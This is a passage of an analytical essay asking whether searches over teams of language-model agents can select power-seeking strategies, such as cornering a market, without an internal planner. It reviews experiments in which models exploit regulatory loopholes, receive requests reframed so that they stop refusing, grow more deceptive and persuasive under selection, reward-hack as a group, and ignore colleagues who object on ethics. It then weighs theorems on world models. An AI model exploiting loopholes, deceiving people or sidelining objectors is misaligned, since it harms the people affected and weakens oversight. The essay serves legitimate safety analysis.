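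A pair of policies played 100 games of up to 1,000 steps, each from a random starting position. If the pursuer caught the evader at step n, the evader scored n/1000 and the pursuer scored 1 − n/1000. Each version of the search ran until it had 250 policies per side. The most elaborate version kept an archive. It added a new policy if it differed enough from those already there, and otherwise kept the better of the new policy and its nearest neighbour.

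The searches produced many different methods. Some policies predicted the opponent's position with Kalman filters, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, and others invented imaginary obstacles to hide beside. Some of the best pursuers planned ahead by simulating possible future moves and picking the most promising direction. The search kept these planners even though it scored candidates only on how long the chase lasted. The best evaders used simpler methods, such as working out where the pursuer was heading and moving away from it.

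To see how much of this came from the search, Dharna and colleagues ran a version in which GPT-4o wrote a new policy after seeing a previous one but no scores. This version also produced pursuers that did better than two of the human-designed ones, although it had trouble producing good evaders. The differences between the champions of the various versions were not statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o already knew the relevant control methods from textbooks and public code. The designers hadn't put these methods in, but GPT-4o very probably had, so the pursuers fail the test of novelty. The evaders are slightly better evidence that feedback helped, since two of the versions that used scores produced evaders that matched a human-designed one.

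Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched for something much closer to an agent composition: the rules of conduct that a group of agents shares. Six agents, all running on the same language model, live on a grid of six by six squares. They form two teams, and each team collects materials for a building project. After every tenth turn the simulation removes the agent that has contributed least, so two of the six remain after 40 turns. Agents can also send messages, give materials away, steal from each other and attack each other. The search varied only the written rules. It began with rules that told agents to sabotage the other team, and a language model revised them over 30 iterations. The score was

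S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is the share of the projects completed, V is the share of agents still alive at the end and C measures thefts and attacks. With at most two survivors, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2/6 = 0.6. Kumar and colleagues compared the best evolved rules with three other sets, running each ten times.

| Rules | Score | Projects completed | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
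|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage the other team | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Human-written: be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The top evolved rule requires agents to deposit any material their team needs as soon as they have it. Another rule limits broadcasts to rich finds. Under the human-written rules, agents often announced what they were carrying when they could have deposited it.

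Kumar and colleagues say that the search had no explicit guidance toward cooperation. This is hard to accept for conflict avoidance, because the score subtracts points for conflict and the generator received the conflict rate before each revision. The evolved rule against attacking even includes the reason "minimizing conflict protects score". The agents' near-silence is more plausibly a discovery, since the score doesn't measure communication. But the prompt for revising the rules included questions about whether they were specific enough, whether their order of priority was optimal and whether agents were wasting turns. The generator still had to identify talking as the waste, but the prompt had already directed it to look for that kind of fault.

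The comparison with Claude is also uneven. Claude wrote its rules once, without feedback. Kumar and colleagues say it knew the objective, but the prompt they print leaves out the scoring formula. In the prompt, agents can carry only one item at a time, while the description of the simulation includes no limit. A fairer test would have let Claude write as many sets of rules as the search produced and kept the best.

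A more basic problem is that the reported figure of 91 percent is impossible under the stated rules. One of the six agents leaves after every ten rounds, so together they have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns. An agent gathers at most one unit per turn, and the two projects need 300 units. Even if no agent ever spent a turn moving or making a deposit, they could gather only 60 percent of what the projects need. The simulation may differ from its description, or its code may credit agents with more than they gathered. In the second case, the search may have found a bug as well as a better way to cooperate. The evolved rules may still be the best of the four sets, but the size of their lead is unreliable.

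### New combinations of known ideas

A clearer case comes from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models revise computer programs and an automatic test scores them. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used it to search for better ways to solve games with hidden information, such as poker. The candidates were algorithms for finding strategies, rather than strategies themselves.

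The score is exploitability, which measures how much the players could gain by changing their strategies. For N players with a combined set of strategies σ, it is

Expl(σ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, σᵢ′ is any strategy that player i could switch to and σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if both players always choose rock, each could gain a point by switching to paper, so exploitability is 1. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can gain anything and exploitability is 0. The evaluator calculates this exactly by going through every possible course of the game. It therefore has a complete model of each game, but nothing in the score describes how a good algorithm would work.

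One search started from counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method that plays a game against itself many times. At each decision, the method tracks regret, or how much more each alternative would have earned. It favours actions with positive regret, and at the end it outputs the average of its strategies from all the rounds. The search could rewrite the code that adds up regret, turns regret into a strategy and takes the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the changes, and the evaluator measured exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four small card and dice games.

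The winning algorithm had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games in a comparison with human-designed algorithms, and the search had not used 14 of those 18 games. Li and colleagues then removed its features one at a time. On the unseen games, three of them mattered a great deal:

- The algorithm leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average. Without this delay, exploitability was typically about 100 times higher.
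- It cuts old negative regret by between a half and two-thirds in every round, so a bad record is soon forgotten. Without its separate treatment of positive and negative regret, exploitability was about 12 times higher.
- It adjusts its strategy in anticipation of the next round. Without this prediction, exploitability was about 8 times higher.

Some human-designed algorithms already treated positive and negative regret separately, and others already used prediction. Gemini could probably draw on both, since it was instructed to act as an expert in game theory and was sometimes asked for ideas inspired by its expert knowledge. The extreme settings and the particular combination seem new to Li and colleagues, and seem absent from the published algorithms they compared. This is less novel than inventing the parts, but it is the kind of novelty that matters for the trading firm, where every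 policy is familiar and only the combination corners the market.

Li and colleagues report only one run of the search, so another run might have found something else or nothing. They compare the result with human-designed algorithms but not with what Gemini would write without seeing any scores, a comparison that was very informative in the game of tag. The 500-round delay is also exactly half the length of the test, so the search may have partly fitted the delay to that length.

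Selection also kept features that did little or nothing. In a second search, for rules that choose which opponents to train against, the winning design blended two methods and changed the blend over time. Removing either feature made almost no difference on the training games and slightly improved results on unseen ones. The winner of the first search, Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR, is named after a mechanism that responds to sudden swings in regret, but that mechanism helped only on the training games and hardly mattered on unseen ones. Li and colleagues could tell which features mattered only by removing them and rerunning the tests. When they kept the first winner's three important features and simplified the rest, the resulting algorithm typically had about 24 percent lower exploitability than the original on unseen games.

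## Have they found strategies that win power over people, markets or rules?

A direct test of the selection view would search over combinations of agents, score each one by something that power helps to obtain, such as profit or votes, and then check what the highest-scoring combinations controlled. No such study was known as of October 2026, though one may exist. The nearest experiments either use a suitable score on a single model or study teams of agents without searching over combinations.

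### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Like a score, a regulation sets measurable conditions that capture only part of what its writers want. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model trained to do well under a regulation would find its loopholes. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they reconstructed a real regulation, such as the rules on drug patents or airline tickets, as it stood before amendments closed its known loopholes. They kept the amendments hidden as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the remaining 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

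The model that writes the plans sees the regulation, its own role and the scoring rules. In a social media system, for example, a plan earns a point for every 1,000 views and loses 100 points if the platform suspends the account. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes. Training goes in rounds:

1. The model writes six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each plan and picks out the actions it would trigger from a fixed list. It then applies written rules about the effects of each action and adds up the points. The first model never sees the list or the rules about effects.
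3. A plan that breaks a current regulation earns nothing. Any other plan earns R = η + q, where q is its rank within the group on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't.
4. Training adjusts the first model's weights to make the better plans more likely.
5. Each successful loophole leads to a new regulation against it, so later plans have to find something else.

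Ten rounds produce 60 plans, and Liu and colleagues gave the same budget to three methods that don't change the model's weights. Best-of-N writes 60 plans at once, with no feedback. Iterative prompting shows the model the growing list of new regulations. Evolutionary search, the closest of the three to the searches over agents, uses a language model to combine and alter two high-scoring plans, then keeps the best scorers for the next cycle.

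In the table, recall is the share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited. The last column gives a language model's rating, from 1 to 4, of whether a real actor could carry out the plans.

| Method | Recall, real regulations | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds | Feasibility, real regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% | not given |
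| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% | 2.78 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% | 1.91 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% | 2.80 |

On the real regulations, evolutionary search covered no more loopholes than 60 plans written without feedback, but it did about eight points better on the planted loopholes. Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, though that comparison has no margins of error, and it did worse than plain sampling in the invented worlds. So most of the recall seems to come from what the model could already write without feedback, and how much feedback adds varies between sets.

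The evolved plans were also much less feasible on the real regulations. They were rated highest for severity, meaning the harm they would do if carried out, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to made-up institutional detail. This is a natural result of selecting plans by how a language model scored them on paper, since a plan could earn points for steps that no real company could take.

Some plans matched nothing in the answer key. After near-duplicates were removed, these made up 12.8 percent of the plans from reinforcement learning on the real regulations and 10.9 percent of those from evolutionary search. In the invented worlds, the shares were 32.6 and 10.8 percent. Liu and colleagues treat this share as a measure of novelty, but warn that the answer key is incomplete and that unmatched plans need to be checked to see whether they would work. An unmatched plan may be a known loophole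 missing from the key, or no loophole at all.

A deeper limit on what the system could discover is that its builders wrote the list of actions and the effects of each one before training began. In the planted cases, they also wrote the rules that let the loophole earn points. A plan could earn points only through those actions and effects, so an idea that the builders hadn't provided for could not score. An unforeseen combination of listed actions might still work, as the combination of policies does for the trading firm, but the experiment did not separate such combinations from loopholes that the builders already knew.

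These loopholes differ widely in how much power they give. In the airline system, travellers save money with tricks such as booking a longer trip and leaving at the stopover, but they gain no control over anyone. The loopholes in the drug-patent system come much closer to cornering a market. Patent holders could delay a generic rival by several 30-month periods until Congress limited them to one in 2003. The model's early plans exploited these repeated delays. Its next plans involved paying rivals to delay their products, which the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013, and later plans extended protection through reformulated versions of a drug. Bills before Congress would restrict some of these later tactics, but none had passed by 2026.

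All the drug-patent tactics keep competitors out of a market, so they are power-relevant strategies. Liu and colleagues see the step from old reforms to pending ones as a sign of novelty. However, a bill to ban a tactic has to describe it, and such descriptions may well have been in the model's training data. The invented worlds partly check for this by removing the familiar names. Plain sampling still found about 60 percent of the loopholes there, which suggests the model can find many of them from the rules alone.

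Several safeguards had little effect. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20, and the gains did not change. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed roughly flat. This is probably partly due to the model's existing knowledge, since plain sampling finds over half of the loopholes with no penalties or rewards to learn from. On three of the real regulations, the best of several changes to the training method reduced recall only from 70 to 57 percent. The model often refused when asked bluntly to find a loophole, but almost never refused when asked for a plan that scored well.

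The model also reviewed its own plans but flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes. It was better at catching those with an obvious legal or ethical problem than those that depended on vague procedures or on how institutions interact. This suggests that reading the policies could easily miss something like the corner, which depends entirely on interaction.

Liu and colleagues checked the two language-model steps against human judgment. The model that matched plans to known loopholes agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs, and people accepted 89.8 percent of the readings that turned plans into actions. They also asked the plan-writing model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. They take this as evidence that the plans were not simply tuned to what the simulator scored highly. But training can fit a model to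 a quirk that it can't describe when asked, just as the seekers in hide-and-seek learned to ride boxes without a theory of the simulator.

The researchers present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of real economic damage. They note that the simulator simplifies how people exploit and close loopholes, that they tested no closed frontier models, and that the judge may give too much credit to broad plans. The airline plan, for example, lists many tricks in a few sentences, and the judge counted it as a match for nine of the ten known loopholes.

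SocioHack falls short as a test of the selection view because it doesn't search over combinations of agents. One model writes each plan from start to finish. It also can't show that a strategy arose without a planner, because every candidate is a plan for scoring points, written by a model that has read the scoring rules.

### Winning customers, voters and readers

Other experiments have selected for influence over people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, commented on the messages and chose between them. The researchers then trained the model only on the winner. In a second version, called text feedback, the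 model also learned to predict the comments.

This is simple generate-and-test, except that selection changes the model's weights. The evaluator is a majority vote. No part of the score rewards deception, and the models were instructed to stay truthful.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 percent of contests against the original. False content means misrepresentation of a product in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

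| Task and model | Gain over the original | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model became more persuasive and less truthful. Llama's social media posts showed the opposite pattern. Populist language in election statements also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama.

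The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the two figures come from different models and training methods. The gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the rise came from Qwen trained with the simpler method. The percentages are also relative increases, mostly on low rates. The largest, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent in the table.

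It is also unclear how much selection contributed to the rise. In one case, the trained model described a phone-watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, a claim that might help sales. In another, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. That change seems unlikely to attract more readers, so it looks more like an ordinary error. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. Also comparing them with models trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown whether training itself makes a small model less accurate.

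Some results also depended on the audience. When the simulated people had demographic profiles instead of biographies, persuasion still improved, and misrepresentation and populism still increased. But election disinformation no longer rose on average, and messages encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

The gains from selection by a simulated audience carried over to real people, at least in sales. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in simulation.

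Votes are a relevant score for studying power, because a candidate who wins enough of them gains office. But exaggeration and populism are old methods. A single model also wrote each message, so the experiment could not show a strategy that exists only in how several agents are arranged.

### Teams that were never put through a search

The best evidence on arrangements of agents comes from the Anthropic-led study of AI organisations by Shen and colleagues. They gave 12 tasks to teams of agents and to single agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy was asked for a business proposal in a situation based on conduct that US federal agencies had punished. In the other two, a software team wrote a program to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients should get treatment for sepsis.

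The consultancy agents had separate roles and communicated by email. A language model graded their proposals for business value against criteria from a consulting competition, and for ethics against the constitution Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave. Code measured the software results directly. For news, the business measure was total views and the ethical measure was the share of misinformation. For sepsis, they were the average cost per patient and the share of missed cases. All scores ran from 0 to 1.

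In one consultancy task, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The task echoes the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that agreed in 2011 to pay $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending. According to Shen and colleagues, a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory. It proposed financial health programmes instead, and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postal areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It added a compliance plan that would reduce attention from regulators by presenting the scheme as wider access to credit. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

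That proposal is modestly relevant to power, since repeated refinancing would give the bank a lasting hold on its borrowers. But it was only a document, with no simulated borrowers who could refuse the loans and no regulator who might see through the compliance plan, so the business score measures how good the idea looked to a grader.

Single agents scored higher than teams on ethics partly because they refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, about 78 percent of the gap remained. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

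The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. And when some agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came mostly from agents that had not objected. This could happen without any agent intending to produce an unethical proposal, although some did choose to cut off colleagues who objected.

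Much of the effect disappeared with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agent tasks. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
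| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

In the consultancy and sepsis care tasks, the newer model nearly closed both gaps between teams and single agents. In the news task, it made teams and single agents more cautious by the same amount, so the difference in ethics stayed the same. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Single agents running on GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. So there is strong evidence that teams behave worse than individuals for some models and tasks, but only weak evidence that they do in general.

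Shen and colleagues came close to a search when they sampled 90 consultancies at random. The consultancies varied in structure, size (3 to 16 agents), mix of roles, who could email whom, and how many agents were told to ignore ethics. Structure made little difference, although hierarchies and hub-and-spoke teams scored slightly worse on both business and ethics. The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more. A higher share raised the business score and lowered the ethics score.

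But nobody kept the best of the 90 teams and built new ones from them. We can only infer that selection on the business score alone would have favoured teams over single agents for Opus 4.1 and, among the teams, would have tended to favour those with more agents told to ignore ethics. Such a search could produce less ethical teams without measuring ethics.

The same inference gives a much milder result for Opus 4.5. In consultancy and sepsis care, teams and single agents scored so similarly that selection would have had little effect, though in news it would still have favoured the team that recommended more misinformation. Business value also doesn't always conflict with ethics. When Shen and colleagues hand-wrote instructions telling every agent to ignore ethics, two of the ten consultancy tasks still produced proposals that did well on both business value and ethics.

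The study also started with agents that could recognise a harmful proposal, and some of them objected to it. The harmful ideas, such as predatory lending, were already familiar, and federal agencies had punished them. A search over these teams might have shown that selection favours harmful arrangements, but showing that selection invents new strategies would have required different tasks.

### Other near misses

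Several smaller experiments have combined competition with selection or self-revision. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts, then reflected on the result and rewrote their own instructions. When allowed to deceive, an agent running on Qwen3-Max raised its share of wins from 12 to 56 percent after one revision and made false claims more often. However, before any revision, the six models in the study already made false claims in at least 84 percent of single-round sessions, even when their instructions didn't mention deception. The revision seems to have made them better at something they already did. The agents also did a good deal of planning, since they studied why they lost and rewrote their instructions in order to win.

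In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed that kind of planning. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their instructions, earned money by answering arithmetic questions. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions. Neither the agents nor the model that altered the instructions received the payment rule or any information about how well the agents had done.

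Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market that charged agents for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent over 25 rounds. The market didn't reward wrong answers, but shorter answers were cheaper, and the agents made more mistakes when they wrote less. In a version with random replacement, a control that El and Zou's experiment lacks, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. So selection caused the fall, even though no agent aimed for it. However, the agents only answered arithmetic questions, so they had no way to control one another or the market, and the experiment varied individual instructions, not the arrangement of a team.

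Searches over groups of agents also exist, but their scores have little to do with power. Kumar and colleagues searched for shared rules of conduct, and they note that evolutionary searches with language models have mostly aimed at mathematics and algorithm design. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) evolved the controllers of opposing red and blue teams, but success meant a higher reward in a contest that had no market or institution to control.

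*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, covers methods that evolve a system's entire design. It mentions a case in which multi-agent systems met a safety objective by giving harmless but useless answers. This is reward hacking by a group, but it reduces the group's influence.

The parts of a direct test therefore exist separately. A researcher could put teams like those of Shen and colleagues in charge of a simulated bank, with borrowers who can leave and rivals who can respond, and run a search that keeps and varies the most profitable teams. Comparing these teams with a second population in which survival is random would show what selection had added. The researcher would also have to measure the bank's control, for instance by counting the borrowers with nowhere else to go, and keep that figure out of the score used to select teams.

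## Must the evaluator model the whole objective?

A search that ranks banks by profit, or trading firms by cash, relies on its evaluator to pick the winners. According to the hidden-planner view, the evaluator needs a model of the whole objective to do this, which would make the evaluator a planner. Whether that is right depends on what "modeling an objective" means, and it can mean at least four different things.

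### Four meanings of the question

For the trading firm, the claim could mean that the evaluator does any of the following:

- It states the criterion, which is the rule that defines success. Here, the firm with the most cash on the last day wins.
- It predicts which actions meet the criterion. Given a composition that has never run, it can estimate how much cash the firm would end up with.
- It represents the winning strategy. It contains a description of the corner, in which the firm fills its warehouse, ties up the suppliers and follows its rivals' prices upwards.
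- It represents power as a means. It contains the information that control over supply is a way of getting cash.

A component can predict results, describe a strategy, or represent power as a means without doing the other two. A table listing the final cash of all 4,294,967,296 compositions would predict perfectly and, at four bytes per entry, take up only about 17 gigabytes, but it would not include the reason any composition did well. A business plan could describe every step of cornering the market without mentioning that the steps give the firm control over anyone. A textbook remark that monopolists can charge high prices represents power as a means, but it gives no strategy for this market.

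An auditor gets no warning of a market corner from an evaluator that contains only the criterion. An evaluator that predicts outcomes might provide a warning, but only if the auditor asks about the right composition and looks at more than the cash. The auditor could see the danger directly by reading the evaluator only if it represented the strategy, or at least power as a means.

### What counts as an optimizer

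One argument for the hidden-planner view relies on the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. The search over trading firms, taken as a whole, fits this definition because it searches through compositions and uses the cash rule as its objective function. So anyone who calls the search an optimizer in this sense accepts that some part of it explicitly represents the criterion.

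The definition of an optimizer requires nothing more. The objective function doesn't have to describe the candidates that score well or include anything about power. The definition covers planning algorithms, which predict how plans will turn out, and learning algorithms, which can score a neural network by trying it on data. But a definition can't show that every process that finds good strategies must be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues apply the definition to natural selection only as an analogy, and they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

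"Risks from Learned Optimization" also separates what a system does from how it works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. The person who designed it was the optimizer. The winning trading firm could be like the bottle cap. The search optimized the firm for cash, but none of its eight agents needs to have looked for a way to corner the market.

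The firm could also turn out to contain a planner. Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimizer for an optimizer that another optimizer finds. Similarly, some of the best pursuers in the game of tag were planners. But those planners were in the candidates, and selecting them did not make the evaluator any more complicated.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, make what sounds like a much stronger claim. A regulator acts on a system to keep its outcomes steady, as an airport's control tower does when snow disrupts the flights. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome, which S and R determine together. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

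H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes it as low as possible.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state of the system, so that R = h(S) for some function h. To prove it, suppose that an optimal regulator, faced with the same state, sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always bringing about whichever is more common overall, but this is impossible because an optimal regulator already has the lowest entropy it can achieve. So every response it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can always use just one of them without raising the entropy.

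Conant and Ashby call the function h a model of the system, but h may contain very little information about the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that h could be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens could count as a model. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though these are unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also a poor measure of business success, since a firm that goes bankrupt every year has perfectly steady outcomes.

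The evaluator of the trading firms only reads a balance after the year is over and sends nothing to suppliers or rivals, so it isn't a regulator. Conant and Ashby's theorem therefore doesn't show that the evaluator must do any of the four things, even state the criterion. The firm is closer to being a regulator, since its pricing agent gives a fixed response to each price that rivals set. That would make the pricing policy a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, although it predicts nothing. They also allow that a model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", in which case the search would produce the model and could begin without it.

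In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the researcher John Wentworth calls the title and summary of the original Good Regulator paper possibly the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He then works out when a regulator does need a model. His regulator first receives data X about the system and stores a summary of it. It later receives information about which of many possible decisions it faces, and must choose using only that information and the summary.

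Imagine a scout who visits the chemical suppliers and can send the firm only a short note. The scout doesn't know whether the firm will want to buy from the suppliers, lend to them or take one over, so the note has to cover whatever could matter to any of these decisions. Wentworth proves that the smallest summary that still allows the best decision in every case is equivalent to

P(S | X)

which is the probability of each state of the system given the data. A regulator that stores this has a model in the ordinary sense.

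The proof requires the regulator to decide optimally, receive its information in stages and store as little as possible. It also requires the possible decisions to be so varied that any difference in the probabilities would change the best choice in at least one of them. The cash evaluator fails this last condition because it only ever decides which balance is the largest. An evaluator that might later have to rank the same firms by market share, debt or some measure not yet announced would need to store much more about them. Even then, the theorem would only require it to store how likely various states of the market are. That would help it predict, but it wouldn't have to describe the corner or represent control over suppliers as useful.

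Later versions of the theorem don't close this gap. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows for random noise in the outcomes, which any real market would have, but it still concerns a regulator that acts on the system. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that researchers on artificial life have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model, but prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as if it had one. An auditor needs to know what a component contains, and an interpretation that fits every successful regulator doesn't reveal that.

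### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most rigorous argument for the hidden-planner view. They argue that any agent that can reach a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its world, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The term "world model" is also used more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators.

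Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A goal can have up to n steps that the agent must complete in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities must not change over time. Under these conditions, someone who knows only what the agent would do for each goal can estimate every P with an error of at most

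√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n greater than 1. Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90 percent as well as possible, so that δ is 0.1. If it can handle goals of 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.105. If it can handle 501 steps, the error is at most about 0.033. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore encode more accurate models.

The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose we want to know the chance that a supplier accepts an exclusive contract. The agent has to bet on either "at most k acceptances" or "more than k" and then make 100 offers, and it succeeds if its bet is right. A competent agent picks the more likely side. If it bets on "more than 29" when k is 29, but switches to "at most 30" when k is 30, the chance of acceptance is about 30 percent. So we can estimate the probability from the agent's choices, even if no one can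 find it written down inside the agent. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan.

The evaluator of the trading firms doesn't meet these conditions. It takes no actions in the market, and it has one criterion instead of a wide range of goals. However long the trading year is, the evaluator only has to pick the largest number at the end. Its job is closer to a case in which Richens and colleagues prove that no world model is necessary. An agent whose goals must all be met on the next step can be optimal without encoding anything about the probabilities.

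The search needs little advance knowledge because it runs thousands of firms that fail, and each trial supplies information that it would otherwise have had to predict. A defender of the hidden-planner view could reply that the whole search is the agent, since it takes in a criterion and returns a firm that does well by it. But the agent that Richens and colleagues describe would need to know a great deal in advance because it has to succeed without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it. If the trials take place in a simulation, the search does contain a world model, but the builders put it there when they wrote the simulator.

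Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, see only part of their surroundings and do well only on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) is another extension of this kind. Nayebi's proof also uses bets. Suppose one option succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. An agent that picks the worse option with probability w loses a fraction

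(0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 × w = 0.75w

of the best possible success rate. If it loses only 3 percent, then it picks the worse option at most 4 percent of the time, so it must be able to tell the two apart.

By the same reasoning, the theorem doesn't require an agent to distinguish situations that its goals never test, as Nayebi notes. An evaluator can rank closing balances correctly without distinguishing a firm that cornered the market from one that simply sold well, so if ranking is its only job, it needn't represent the difference.

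When the conditions are met, the theorem shows little more than that the agent has a predictive model. The agent's model of how suppliers respond may imply that cornering the market would be profitable, just as the rules of chess imply which openings are strong, but the agent needn't have a description of that strategy or represent power as a means. Richens and colleagues point out that the probabilities they recover generally don't show which of two variables influences the other when both change in the same step. A model could therefore predict that free suppliers will become scarce and prices will rise without representing that the scarcity raises the prices.

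### Selection by measured results

The main opposing argument is that an evaluator doesn't have to predict outcomes, because the trial produces them. A coach with a stopwatch can pick the fastest of sixteen runners without understanding muscles or technique. Similarly, if a firm really trades for a year, its closing balance reflects the contracts its suppliers signed and the sales it made when rivals ran out of stock. The evaluator only has to read the balance.

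Information theory gives a rough measure of how little the evaluator has to contribute. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. There are 16⁸ = 2³² compositions, so singling out one takes 32 bits. Suppose each round runs sixteen firms, and the evaluator reports only which one has the most cash, using a scoring rule that fits on one line. There are sixteen possible reports, so each conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Singling out one composition therefore takes at least 32 / 4 = 8 rounds, or 128 trading years.

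Eight rounds is a minimum, and a real search would probably need many more. Eight would be enough if each policy affected cash separately, because the search could then test all sixteen forecasting policies in one round, all sixteen purchasing policies in the next, and so on. But the policies behind the corner don't affect cash separately, since buying early pays off fully only in combination with the contracts. However, only three roles matter to the corner, and choosing three policies takes 12 bits. Naming the best of 10,000 random firms can convey up to 13.3 bits, so one very large round could be enough.

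The information about which firm wins comes from the market, which responds differently to different firms, and the evaluator passes on a small part of that information. By the end of the search, the winning composition is in the archive, and the evaluator's line of code is unchanged. That line specifies the criterion, but the evaluator has not had to predict anything or represent either the corner or power as a means.

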